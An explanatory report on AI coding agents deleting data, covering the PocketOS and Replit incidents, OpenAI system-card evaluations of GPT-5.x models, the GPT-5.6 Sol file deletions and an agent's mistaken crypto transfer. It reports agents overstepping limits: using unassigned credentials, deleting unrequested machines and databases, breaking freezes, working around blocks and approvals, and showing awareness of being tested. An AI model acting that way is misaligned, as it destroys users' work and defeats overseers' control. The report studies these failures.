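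So a full record of the earlier state survived, which is the first of Waghmare and Sufi's three conditions for an exact undo. PocketOS did not meet the second, because it could not write that record back without help. For PocketOS and its agent, the deletion was irreversible until Railway helped. Even then, the recovery can't have been a simple restore, because the rental companies had presumably been entering new bookings into the old copy since Saturday, and someone had to combine them with Friday's data.

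### What makes a database reversible

Unlike a code repository, a database normally keeps only the current values, so someone has to arrange for copies of earlier ones. Whether those copies help depends on what went wrong.

A backup on the same volume as the data can restore a column that an agent drops, and Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends such backups for bad updates and mistakes in the data. Crane therefore goes too far in arguing that they protect against none of the failures that matter. They do fail when an agent deletes the volume, because the same command deletes the backup. A backup is safe from an agent only if nothing the agent can reach, including a token left in a file, can be used to delete it.

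The age of the usable copy determines how much data is lost. If a company copies its database once a day, a deletion at a random moment destroys 12 hours of new data on average and 24 at worst. PocketOS's usable copy was about 90 days old.

*Point-in-time recovery* nearly closes this gap. The database logs every change, and the provider stores the log elsewhere, along with occasional full copies of the database. To restore the database as it was at 14:05, the software loads the last full copy made before then and repeats the logged changes up to 14:05. For MySQL, a widely used database system, Railway sends the log to that storage every minute, so a deletion should destroy only about a minute of data.

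The log lasts seven days, however, and an agent's mistake can go unnoticed for longer. Deleting a whole database causes an outage within minutes, but dropping a column used only for annual renewal notices might cause no trouble for months. By then, every surviving backup could be missing the column too.

Restoring an old copy of a database can also erase data that arrived after the mistake, such as the customer who signed up at step 60 of the table migration. For Postgres, another common database system, Railway's point-in-time recovery creates a second database next to the live one instead of overwriting it. The company can then copy the lost `email` column into the live database and keep the new customer. Somebody still has to decide which address is right for customers who changed theirs in between.

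All of this has to work when data is lost, so Railway's guide warns that a backup nobody has restored is unverified and explains how to practice restoring one.

### When the provider is wrong too

Others have misjudged what could be restored, as the Replit agent did. Eleven days before the PocketOS incident, a Railway customer deleted the wrong volume with the same type of request (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgress volume lost*). The post doesn't mention an AI agent. The customer asked whether Railway had any copy, even one from its own infrastructure. An employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that only deletions made through the dashboard could be reversed within 48 hours.

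Railway then recovered PocketOS's data after the same kind of deletion. Perhaps the employee didn't know about the disaster backups, or Railway didn't normally use them to repair a customer's mistake. Crane's post had also attracted a lot of attention, which may have mattered. Still, an agent that had read Railway's documentation and asked its support staff would have concluded that the data were gone.

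Before a deletion, an agent that wrongly believes the data can't be recovered will probably stop and ask, which does little harm. The more dangerous mistake is to believe in a backup that doesn't exist. After a deletion, wrongly believing that the data are gone is more dangerous, because someone who believes this may stop looking for them or overwrite what is left. A sensible agent would therefore assume before it acts that nothing can be restored, and after a mistake would leave everything untouched until a person with access to the backups has checked.

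### The dispute over blame

Crane blames Cursor and Railway, and leaves the model's responsibility for a later article. PocketOS was using the model Crane considered the best on sale, and both Cursor's instructions and the company's own told it not to take destructive steps. Cursor also advertised guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production systems. Crane concludes that written instructions are only advice to a model, and that the software receiving a command has to enforce the limits. Experiments by Mao and colleagues give this some support, since a gate in the harness prevented slightly more damage than a written rule. But the rule the agent quoted afterwards was about Git commands, and a gate that checked only for those would have let a request to Railway through.

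Abdelwahab holds the agent more responsible, because it treated deletion as a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated, while Railway's software received a valid token and did what it would have done for any program. Abdelwahab also concedes that deletions made through the dashboard could be undone for 48 hours but those made through the API could not, and that Railway's token page didn't make clear how much access each kind of token gave.

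Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about how much access Railway's tokens give. Crane writes that every token has complete power. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one project, or to one environment within it, and that PocketOS's token had the widest access available. Each is partly right. A token limited to staging couldn't have deleted the production volume, but PocketOS wanted a token that could only change domains, and none of the ordinary tokens Abdelwahab lists is limited to one type of action. PocketOS had also left a powerful token in a file its agent could read, although Crane says the company would never have stored it there if it had known what the token could do.

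Replit accepted most of the blame, while critics criticized the user, Lemkin. The Stack asked why he had believed a language model instead of reading the manual, and doubted whether a quickly built personal project deserved the word "production". The second point affects how much harm the deletion did, but neither excuses a design that let an agent delete live data during a freeze enforced only by its instructions. Lemkin reported that the agent broke the freeze again on 20 July.

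The agent's error and the permission design are easier to judge separately. At PocketOS, the agent used a credential that nobody had given it for the task, on a volume it hadn't identified, to do something nobody had requested. It would have acted badly even if Railway had restored the volume a minute later. The design was dangerous with or without an agent, since a customer had also deleted the wrong volume on 13 April.

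Railway has since changed its programming interface so that users can undo any deletion within 48 hours, and it now delays the deletion of backups too. This would have saved PocketOS's data, since Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. It helps less if nobody notices a deletion for a week. Crane had asked for a confirmation step that an agent can't complete. His suggestions included typing the volume's name, but an agent can do that as easily as a person can. Approval by text message would be an obstacle, as long as the agent can't read the messages.

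### How often this happens

Nobody knows how often agents destroy data. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR chose 18 from its own tests because they were interesting, took 24 from documents published by Anthropic and OpenAI, and received two from anonymous companies. Judging by these sources, the list doesn't seem to include the Replit or PocketOS deletions. METR adds that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents.

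Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* counts 188 cases in which agents caused damage with no attacker involved. Cyera sells data-security software, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. The real number could still be far higher, because a company that quietly restores a backup has little reason to tell anyone. We also can't calculate a failure rate from the count without knowing how many tasks agents ran. The rate would be about one in 5,000 if they ran a million tasks, and about one in five million if they ran a billion.

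Public incident databases depend heavily on press coverage. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1469* (2026) is based on three news reports about PocketOS, though it does mention the recovery. The database also groups an event with an earlier one if the cause, harm and AI system are the same, so it has fewer entries than there were events. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has an AI-generated summary that reports a 30-hour outage and "significant data loss". The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it refers to the wait for an answer from Railway. The data was recovered. Another OECD entry, *OpenClaw AI Agent Causes Data Loss and Faces Major Security Breach* (2026), combines an agent's deletion of emails and files with a security flaw that let websites take over agents.

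Individual reports continue to appear, including some of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 deleting users' files, but they can't show whether agents are more careless than people. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April would not appear in any of these counts. A fair comparison would require the number of destructive commands that agents and people each run, how many were mistakes, and how many of those mistakes were undone.

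## OpenAI's coding models and the training against destructive actions

The agents at Replit and PocketOS both had instructions that should have stopped them. Another way to make an agent careful is to train the model itself, which OpenAI has been trying with its coding models since 2025. It publishes the results in *system cards*, the reports on risks and safety tests that accompany its new models. The models run mainly in Codex, OpenAI's harness for programming work.

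### A simulated user who gets in the way

A coding agent often works in the same folder as its user. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) reports that the company's Codex models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits the user had made during the task. The card doesn't explain why. Perhaps an agent that finds a file different from the version it wrote mistakes the change for an error and restores its own version.

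A harmless-sounding request can lead to the same damage. If a user tells an agent to "reset the branch", the agent may run `git reset --hard`, which discards uncommitted changes to the files Git is tracking, no matter who made them. Git normally has no copy of those changes to restore.

As a remedy, OpenAI added a simulated user to the reinforcement learning. While the model worked on a task, the simulated user made edits that conflicted with the model's own, and the model earned a reward if it didn't revert them. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had this training in November 2025, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) describes the same method for GPT-5.2-Codex. According to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI also added instructions to that model's harness so that the model would clarify conflicting edits with the user before continuing.

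To measure the effect, OpenAI built a test of whether a model preserves a user's changes and avoids destructive actions. The last three scores below come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026).

| Model | Score | What OpenAI changed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Codex | 66% | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 70% | Earlier model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 75% | Simulated user in training |
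| GPT-5.2-Codex (December 2025) | 76% | Same training |
| GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 88% | Same training, plus instructions in the harness |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | Later model, for comparison |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | 90% | Training to undo only its own changes |

The scores rose a lot, but it's hard to tell how much of the rise came from training with the simulated user. The first model with that training scored 5 points higher than its predecessor, which had gained 4 points without it. The big jump came with GPT-5.3-Codex, when OpenAI also added the instructions. Successive models differ in many other ways, and none of the cards compares the same model with and without the training.

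In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, Zvi welcomed the improvement but pointed out that a score of 88% still leaves 12%. OpenAI designs the test to provoke mistakes, so the 12% isn't a failure rate for ordinary work.

### Undoing only its own work

An agent that never reverts anything would do well on a test of preserving other people's edits, but it couldn't repair its own mistakes. Suppose an agent changes 20 files, and the user corrects two of them by hand and then asks the agent to undo its work. The agent has to remove its changes and leave the user's corrections in place. Restoring the whole folder would erase the corrections too, as happened to a colleague's later edit in Waghmare and Sufi's tests.

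OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 to do this after long tasks and tested four models on it:

| Model | Avoided destructive actions | Preserved the user's work when reverting | Reverted perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76% | 18% | 9% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 88% | 8% | 1% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 86% | 53% | 18% |
| GPT-5.5 | 90% | 57% | 52% |

GPT-5.3-Codex was much better than GPT-5.2-Codex at avoiding destructive actions but scored worse on both measures of undoing. It had apparently learned to leave a user's edits alone during a programming task, and that habit didn't carry over to a task where the goal was to remove changes. Reluctance to revert alone can't explain the lower scores, because the model would then have preserved the user's work far more than 8% of the time.

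GPT-5.4 Thinking preserved the user's work about half the time but rarely finished undoing its own changes. GPT-5.5 preserved the user's work only slightly more often, but it reverted its own changes perfectly nearly three times as often. Training specifically for this skill seems to have helped, as training for correction did in SCoRe, although GPT-5.5 also differs from GPT-5.4 in other ways. GPT-5.5 still failed to undo its changes correctly in almost half of these deliberately hard cases.

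### Taking away the reminders

Instructions to be cautious helped earlier models, both in tests and in use. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in July 2026 in three sizes, called Sol, Terra and Luna. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) says that OpenAI trained these models to maintain a strong standard without extra cautious prompting, while also making them more autonomous.

This is a sensible aim because caution that the model has learned stays with the model. Instructions in one harness don't help someone who runs the model in another, and a long task can push those instructions far back in the context.

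OpenAI reports two scores for each model. The first counts runs in which the model didn't overwrite the user's data, and the second counts runs in which it also completed the task correctly.

| Model | Didn't overwrite | Didn't overwrite and completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 88% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81% | 37% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 73% | 32% |

Sol overwrote data in 17% of runs and GPT-5.5 in 12%, so Sol failed about 40% more often, though OpenAI calls Sol's first score slightly below GPT-5.5's. It is unclear from the card whether GPT-5.5 still had the cautious instructions in this comparison. If it did, Sol may have been the more careful model if neither had them.

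Sol and GPT-5.5 tie on the second score, which is a useful check because a model that did nothing would score 100% on the first measure and zero on the second. Of the runs in which they overwrote nothing, Sol completed the task in about 53% and GPT-5.5 in 50%. Sol was a little more likely to destroy something, but also a little more likely to finish the task when it didn't, which is roughly what one would expect from a model trained for more autonomy.

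Written reminders could still help Sol, as the evidence rule did in the false-accusation experiments.

### The warning before the deletions

The same card contains a more serious warning. To estimate how Sol would behave in daily use, OpenAI took real coding sessions by its staff, stopped each at some point, and had Sol and GPT-5.5 continue from there. Another model simulated the results of any tool calls. A monitor rated the new turn for misaligned behaviour from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking.

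Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI saw a similar increase when it monitored its staff's real use of Sol. OpenAI attributes such behaviour in coding mostly to the model being eager to finish the task and reading instructions loosely, assuming that it may do anything nobody has clearly prohibited. The company also suspects that Sol's greater persistence at the highest reasoning settings contributes, and it found that instructions urging persistence can make the problem worse.

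In one of its examples, a user authorised Sol to delete three remote virtual machines, numbered 1, 2 and 3. Sol couldn't find those names where it looked, so it chose machines 5, 6 and 7 instead, without asking. It killed the processes running on them and forcibly removed working copies of code. Later it acknowledged that uncommitted work on machine 6 might be lost. In another example, Sol searched hidden folders for login credentials and copied them to a different machine to restart a job, much as the agent at PocketOS had used a token it found in an unrelated file.

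OpenAI stressed that the absolute rates were low. In a later comparison on 54,218 internal tasks, reported in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the monitor flagged 73 of Sol's turns at level 3, or about one for every 740 tasks. These flags cover much more than deletions. A company that gave Sol 10,000 similar tasks a day could still expect a dozen or so flags daily.

### The deletions of July 2026

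Reports of lost files began to spread within days of the release. Three of them ended very differently:

- Matt Shumer, who runs the AI company OthersideAI, said Sol had deleted nearly every file on his Mac. Vaughan (2026), in *The Agentic Blast Radius*, places this during a cleanup task. According to 鹭羽 (2026), in *危！GPT-5.6会自动删文件，AI初创老板痛失整台Mac*, Sol told Shumer that it had noticed the deletion and stopped it, but many files were already gone and he couldn't get them back.
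- Bruno Lemos, a developer, had asked for a small set of test data. Sol produced it, ran its tests, and then began a cleanup that nobody had requested, which deleted his production database. As 鹭羽 reports, Lemos had made a backup by hand an hour earlier.
- Joey Kudish, another developer, lost some files that Sol shouldn't have touched, and had backups of them.

Shumer's agent noticed its mistake almost at once, unlike the agent in the table migration. This made little difference, because a computer can delete thousands of files in the time it takes a model to read one result.

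On 16 July Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, published an explanation, which Willison (2026) quotes. OpenAI had investigated a handful of reports and found that the deletions most often happened when the user had given Codex full access to the computer, without the usual protections, and the model tried to redefine `$HOME` to point to a temporary folder. In these cases the model made what Sottiaux called "an honest mistake" and deleted `$HOME` itself.

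`$HOME` is a variable that tells programs where a user's personal folder is. Redefining it for a while is a common trick. If an agent wants to test a program that saves its settings in the personal folder, it can point `$HOME` to an empty temporary folder, run the test, and then clean up with

`rm -rf "$HOME"`

which deletes whatever folder `$HOME` names at that moment, with no trip to the wastebasket. If the new definition still holds, the command removes the temporary folder. But a definition can apply to a single command only, and it disappears when the harness starts a new command session. In either case `$HOME` again means the user's personal folder, and the same line deletes everything in it. Sottiaux's statement doesn't give the exact commands, so this is only one way it could have happened. An agent that stored the temporary location under a new name, such as `$TEST_DIR`, would have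 been much safer. If that definition had disappeared, the command would have had nothing to delete.

The `$HOME` explanation fits Shumer's case well but not Lemos's. Deleting a personal folder doesn't normally empty a production database, and Lemos says Sol deleted data while cleaning up after its tests. That looks more like the overreach described in the system card. Sottiaux said the `$HOME` mistake was the most common pattern, which leaves room for other causes.

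A model trained to respect a user's edits may hold back when it recognises that something belongs to the user. In the `$HOME` case, the model presumably mistook the target for its own temporary folder, so it had no reason to hold back. It needed the habit of checking the target, for example by printing the value of `$HOME` before deleting anything. OpenAI's test of overwriting users' changes doesn't measure that habit directly, which may be why a respectable score on it gave so little warning of this mistake.

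The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* reports that OpenAI called the deletions extremely rare but accepted that they shouldn't happen even with full access. Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* reports that the company said it would change the developer message that instructs the model, steer more users towards safer permission settings and add further safeguards. OpenAI also promised a detailed post-mortem. By changing the developer message, OpenAI is again relying partly on instructions, a week after it published a card that described training the model to need fewer of them.

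By default, Codex runs commands in a *sandbox*, which lets the agent change files only in the project folder and cuts off its network access. Users can turn on Auto-review, in which a second model checks commands that need to run outside the sandbox and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. Vaughan found no reports of deletions when the sandbox or the approval settings were on. This is unsurprising, since a sandboxed agent can't reach a personal folder outside its project or a database across the network. But a sandbox wouldn't protect a user's uncommitted edits inside the project, and the loss of such edits was the problem OpenAI had first set out to solve.

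We can't tell from the reports how often Sol destroyed data. Сизов (2026), in *Нова флагманська модель OpenAI самостійно видаляє файли*, rightly cautions that a few users' accounts aren't statistical evidence that the model is to blame. OpenAI's claim that such data loss is "extremely rare" is just as hard to check without knowing how many sessions ran with full access.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026 with a harder set of tests. OpenAI tested the models in realistic workplace software, such as email and sales systems, with ambiguous instructions, complicated permissions and items that were easy to confuse. Every task could still be done safely. The models worked with or without a *confirmation policy*, a set of instructions about when to stop and get the user's approval. The policy is on by default for ordinary users.

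| Unintended outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any kind | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Unauthorised message to outsiders | 12.9% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Astra without the policy did slightly better on transactions than Sol with it, and much better on messages. This is the best evidence in the cards that a model can learn caution, because training achieved at least as much here as written rules had. OpenAI says it trained Astra to be careful with consequential actions and to follow the policy. But Astra is also more capable, and some of the improvement may come from telling similar items apart more reliably.

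The table also shows that results depend heavily on the choice of test. OpenAI reported that Sol scored 98% on an older test of whether models ask before making a financial transaction. In these workplaces, with the policy, it still made unauthorised transactions in 7.4% of cases. Both models were far more careful about destroying data than about spending money or sending messages, although many payments and messages are harder to undo than the deletion of backed-up data.

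Astra also tried to get around obstacles less often than Sol. OpenAI tested each model just after a warning or an access restriction had blocked it. At the highest reasoning setting, Sol looked for a way around the block in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. In a similar test, Auto-review had just refused a command. Sol tried to get past the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by retrying nearly the same command, and Astra never did. A check in the harness therefore works better with a model that accepts a refusal.

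In the simulation of internal coding work, Astra received 34 level-3 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. In one flagged case, a safeguard allowed releases only from the main version of the code, so Astra rewrote the release program to make an exception and tried to release anyway. In another, it set up an hourly helper agent and turned off the approval of individual actions, which nobody had asked for.

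Some of Astra's good behaviour may be a response to being tested. Its reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of the simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer level 3 flags than Sol, so stated awareness doesn't explain the difference. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found awareness in 41% to 51% of Astra's samples in its own tests of deception and sabotage. It concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in those tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

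Users have also kept reporting destructive actions. In *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers*, lasertiger complains that GPT-6 Sol, a related model, wrecked a server it had only been told to restart, at a cost of over $10,000. This is one user's account, and nobody has publicly confirmed it.

### Training where everything can be reset

One possible reason a capable model deletes first and checks afterwards is that it learned to act in environments that can be reset. This is an inference from how such training works, and the system cards report no test of it.

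During reinforcement learning, the software gives the model a fresh copy of the environment for each attempt. If the model deletes the wrong folder, it loses at most the reward for that attempt, and it loses nothing if it can rebuild the folder. Trying something and fixing the consequences therefore works well, so training makes the model do it more often.

A simple rule shows how far this can differ from real work. Let $p$ be the chance that an action destroys something, $L$ the resulting loss, and $c$ the cost of asking the user first. Asking is worthwhile if

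$$pL > c.$$

In a training environment with an outcome reward of 1 and nobody to answer questions, the model can lose at most that reward, so $L = 1$. A model that stops to ask doesn't finish the task, so $c = 1$ as well. Since $p$ can't exceed 1, asking is never worthwhile. But if a user needs 30 seconds to answer and would need ten hours to replace the lost files, asking is worthwhile when $p$ exceeds 1 in 1,200.

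The history of the Codex models gives this some support. They had trouble with users' edits, which wouldn't occur in a training environment containing only the agent, and OpenAI responded by adding a simulated user. OpenAI also says a model may behave carelessly when it mistakenly believes it is "only in a toy environment". A model trained in disposable folders could well mistake a real folder for a disposable one.

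Astra is the main evidence against the strong version of the argument. It took no destructive actions in the workplace tests, though it presumably learned in resettable environments too, since reinforcement learning on this scale would be impractical otherwise. Training software can restore a folder after an attempt and still penalise the model for deleting it, and OpenAI says that Astra's training penalises unauthorised actions. Destructive actions therefore probably result less from resetting the environment than from scoring only the result, which leaves any other damage unpenalised.

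Other explanations are possible. OpenAI points to Sol's persistence, and a human programmer with no training in resettable environments could also make the `$HOME` mistake. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, penalise only one for damage that doesn't affect the final score, and compare how often each checks before deleting something in an unfamiliar setting.

### The cost of asking too often

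An agent could avoid nearly all of these mistakes by asking before every change, but few people would want to use it. OpenAI counts needless requests for permission as a failure. One of its tests checks for agents that ask when the task is clear and no policy requires approval, which OpenAI classes as a way of avoiding the task. OpenAI says it wants Astra to fill in routine gaps from context and ask when the answer could change the outcome.

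The rule above gives a rough threshold for when the agent should ask. With ten hours of work at stake, the user should want a question whenever the risk is above one in 1,200. If a recent backup reduces the loss to 20 minutes, the threshold rises to one in 40, and the agent can skip most of its questions. For an action that nobody can reverse or compensate for, $L$ stays high, so asking remains valuable.

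Asking also helps only if the agent waits for an answer. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra on simulated cybersecurity challenges, and OpenAI includes the findings in its card. Astra often sought the user's permission for certain actions (81%), but it sometimes went ahead (27%) after receiving only automated messages. In some of those cases, its reasoning shows it had recognised the messages as automated.

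People who get too many requests may also stop reading them, as in the example of the shop's receipts. Codex users can also avoid the requests by giving the agent full access. Sottiaux didn't explain in the statement why the users in July had done so, but not having to approve commands is an obvious attraction. Users who choose full access for that reason also lose the sandbox, which would have stopped the agent from deleting the July users' personal folders.

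## A mistaken crypto transfer, and how payment systems treat errors

On 22 February 2026, an AI agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger 52,439,283 units of the cryptocurrency LOBSTAR. The stranger had asked for about $320. Nik Pash, who works at OpenAI, had set the agent up a few days earlier with $50,000 in SOL, the currency of Solana. Solana is a *blockchain*, a ledger that many computers maintain together without a central operator.

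Strangers had created LOBSTAR in the agent's name and put about 5% of the supply in its wallet. The agent had been regularly buying a few hundred dollars' worth of the token and sending it to people who begged on X, usually with a mocking comment. When one of them wrote that his uncle had caught tetanus from a lobster and needed 4 SOL for treatment, the agent sent him everything it held.

Sikder (2026), in *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet*, values the tokens at roughly $250,000, while SolanaFloor's *The Hardest I Have Ever Laughed* puts them at $441,000. Both figures multiply the token's price by the number of tokens, but nobody could have sold 5% of such a token's supply at that price. The recipient sold tokens within about 15 minutes for around $40,000. SolanaFloor reports that he sold all of them, but Sikder doesn't make clear whether the recipient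 kept some.

### What the agent had forgotten

Pash, writing as pashpashpash, gives his explanation in *My lobster lost $450,000 this weekend*. The agent's harness normally has the model write important facts to disk before the harness shortens a long conversation, but this conversation crashed before the model did so. A tool name had exceeded the model provider's limit of 200 characters, and the provider rejected every request that contained it.

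Pash started a new session and told the agent to read its old conversations. The agent picked up its habit of giving tokens to beggars there, but did not learn that it already held 52 million LOBSTAR tokens. It bought about $300 worth of LOBSTAR, then checked its balance, assumed the whole balance was what it had just bought, and sent it all.

The agent had started with a fresh context, but the wallet still held its earlier balance. AgentRewind did badly for a similar reason when its developers restored the context but not the files. Here, the agent could have avoided the mistake simply by checking the balance before and after the purchase and sending the difference.

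A rival explanation is that the agent put the decimal point in the wrong place and sent a thousand times the 52,439 tokens, worth 4 SOL, that it meant to send. Chloe (2026), in *"Uncle was pinched by a lobster" tricked out of 440,000 dollars*, credits this idea to an X user called Branch. Sikder reports 52,439 tokens as the intended amount, but that figure is conjecture.

A slipped decimal point doesn't fit the figures very well either. At the two published valuations, 52,439 tokens were worth about $250 or $441, and $320 would have bought about 67,000 or 38,000 tokens, respectively. Someone seems to have got 52,439 by dividing the amount sent by 1,000. The slip would also have had to match the agent's entire holding by coincidence. Pash's explanation accounts for the match without a coincidence, so it's much more likely to be right.

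This is still the developer's own account, and SolanaFloor reports that some traders suspected a publicity stunt. The attention brought in money through fees on LOBSTAR trading, and the agent's wallet held over $300,000 by the end of the weekend. This made up for much of the loss, but operators can't count on publicity to recover a mistaken payment.

### Why a payment is hard to roll back

Everyone could see exactly what Lobstar Wilde had sent, when, and to which address, so Waghmare and Sufi's first condition for an exact undo, a full record of the earlier state, was met as fully as it ever is. The other two conditions were not met, because only the recipient could send the tokens back, and he had already sold them to other people.

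A simpler example shows why even the operator of a ledger can't just restore it. Suppose Ann sends Ben $5,000 by mistake. Ben has no other money in his account, and he pays $3,000 of the $5,000 to his landlord, Carla, for rent.

| | Ann | Ben | Carla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the mistake | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
| After the mistake and the rent | $0 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| If the bank restores the old balances | $5,000 | $0 | $0 |
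| If it takes the full amount from Ben | $5,000 | −$3,000 | $3,000 |
| If it takes what Ben has left | $2,000 | $0 | $3,000 |

If the bank restores the old balances, it takes Carla's rent, although she had nothing to do with the mistake. If it takes the full amount from Ben, he owes $3,000, which the bank has to lend him and may never get back. If it takes only what Ben has left, Ann is $3,000 short. However good the bank's records are, someone has to bear the missing $3,000, at least until Ben earns it.

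A code repository rarely has this problem because it can keep copies of a file, so restoring a programmer's old version doesn't require taking it from anyone. Money would be useless if the same dollar could be in two accounts, so returning a mistaken payment means taking the money from someone.

### Settlement finality

Payment systems deal with this by setting a point after which a payment is complete and the sender can't revoke it. Lawyers call this *settlement finality*. Carla can spend her rent because it can't be taken back to correct Ann's mistake. A car dealer can hand over the keys once the money has arrived. If payments stayed revocable for a month, the dealer would have to keep the car that long or charge for the risk.

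Banks also want finality because it helps stop one bank's failure from causing others. If a liquidator could cancel the payments a failed bank had made earlier that day, banks that had already passed the money on would be short, and some might fail too. The European Union's Settlement Finality Directive of 1998 protects payments from such cancellation. A payment order that enters a designated system before insolvency proceedings open stays binding, and participants cannot revoke it after a point set by the system's rules.

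Finality doesn't give Ben a right to keep Ann's money. In most countries, someone who paid by mistake can legally demand the money back, and sue for it if necessary. But Ann has to find Ben, persuade him or a court, and hope that he can still pay. Any refund is a new payment in the other direction, so it is compensation rather than rollback.

A blockchain transfer can be technically final without being legally final. Once Solana's computers have confirmed a transfer, no operator can cancel it. But legal finality on such ledgers depends on a statute recognising it, as Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) point out in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Without such a statute, a court could order a recipient to give back what the ledger shows as his.

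### The same $5,000 mistake by four routes

Say an American consumer asks an agent to pay a $5,000 invoice from a furniture maker. The agent pays a different company with a similar name, which has sold the consumer nothing. The consumer's options depend on how the agent paid.

| Route | Who can return the money | On what ground | Time allowed | Who normally bears the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit card | The card issuer, by a chargeback | The user got nothing for the money | 60 days after the first statement showing the charge, often longer under card-network rules | The company that was paid |
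| Bank debit | The company, or the user's bank if the debit was unauthorised | A refund, or Regulation E | 60 days after the bank sends the statement | The user, unless the company refunds |
| Wire or instant transfer | The recipient's bank, if it agrees | The sender's mistake | No guaranteed period | The user, if the recipient won't pay |
| Stablecoin | The recipient | A request or a lawsuit | No dispute period | The user, if the recipient won't pay |

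**Credit card.** The user has the strongest position here. Regulation Z, the federal rule on consumer credit, treats a charge for goods the buyer didn't accept or the seller didn't deliver as agreed as a billing error. The user has 60 days to report the error in writing, though the card networks' own rules often allow about 120. The issuer has to resolve the dispute within two billing cycles and at most 90 days. It then takes the money back from the seller's bank, which takes it from the seller, in a process called a *chargeback*.

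Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, a law firm's guide, stresses that the merchant bears the loss in practice. That is fair when a company has been paid without providing anything, but less fair when a merchant delivered exactly what an agent ordered and the user, regretting the order, claims there was a problem with the delivery. A merchant with too many chargebacks can also face penalties or lose the ability to take cards.

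In a bank debit, the company pulls the money from the user's account. Under Regulation E, the federal rule on electronic transfers, a consumer can report an unauthorised debit within 60 days of the statement. The bank then has 10 business days to investigate, or up to 45 days if it credits the account in the meantime. But the user gave the agent the account details, so according to Goodwin the law presumes the payment was authorised, even if the agent went beyond what the user intended. The user's best hope is that the company agrees to refund the money.

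Europe treats the same kind of payment differently. Under its main direct debit scheme, a consumer can demand a refund within eight weeks without giving a reason. The technology is much the same on both sides of the Atlantic, but European rules put the burden on the company that collected the money.

In a wire or instant transfer, the user's bank sends the money out. Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which all 50 US states have adopted, governs wires. Once the recipient's bank has accepted a wire, the sender can cancel it only if that bank agrees, and only in a few situations, such as when the payment went to someone who wasn't owed the money. If the bank agrees, it may recover the money from its customer as far as the law of mistake allows, and the sender must cover any loss or legal cost that the cancellation causes the bank.

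Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large payments, and FedNow, its instant system, both make payments final. The sender's bank can ask for a payment back, but the receiving bank can refuse. FedNow works at any hour and delivers money within seconds, so an agent that pays the wrong company at 3 a.m. on a Sunday can complete the mistake before anyone at either bank notices.

A **stablecoin** is a cryptocurrency that an issuer promises to redeem at a fixed value, usually a dollar. If an agent pays the wrong company in stablecoins, the company would have to send the coins back itself. Issuers of the main stablecoins can freeze coins at an address, and US law requires them to be able to do this under a lawful order. They mostly do it in cases of crime or sanctions, so a user who has only paid the wrong company shouldn't expect a freeze. If the address belongs to an account at an exchange,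 the exchange may be able to help. If the agent mistyped the address and nobody holds the key to it, the coins are lost.

Card payments are final even though they can be charged back, because a chargeback is a new payment in the opposite direction between the banks that settled the purchase. Card networks can offer chargebacks because they have contracts with the banks on both sides, and those banks have contracts with the customers and merchants. Similar arrangements could be built on top of wires or stablecoins, but someone would have to pay for handling the disputes.

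### Bithumb's 620,000 bitcoins

A much larger crypto mistake than Lobstar Wilde's, this one involving no AI agent, turned out to be mostly reversible. On 6 February 2026, the South Korean exchange Bithumb was paying promotional rewards to customers. It had planned to give each winner 2,000 won (about $1.40) or more, according to Reuters. Somebody entered the unit as bitcoin instead of won, and Bithumb credited customers with 620,000 bitcoins, worth about $44 billion and equal to almost 3% of all the bitcoins that can ever exist.

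Asia Business Daily's *Bithumb's Mistaken Bitcoin Payout Sparks Controversy Over 'Book Entry' Trades* explains that the credits were entries in the exchange's own books, much like a bank balance. They never went onto the Bitcoin blockchain. Customers could trade the credits inside Bithumb, but actual coins would move only if a customer withdrew them. Within 35 minutes, Bithumb blocked trading and withdrawals for the 695 affected customers, and it recovered 99.7% of the bitcoins the same day.

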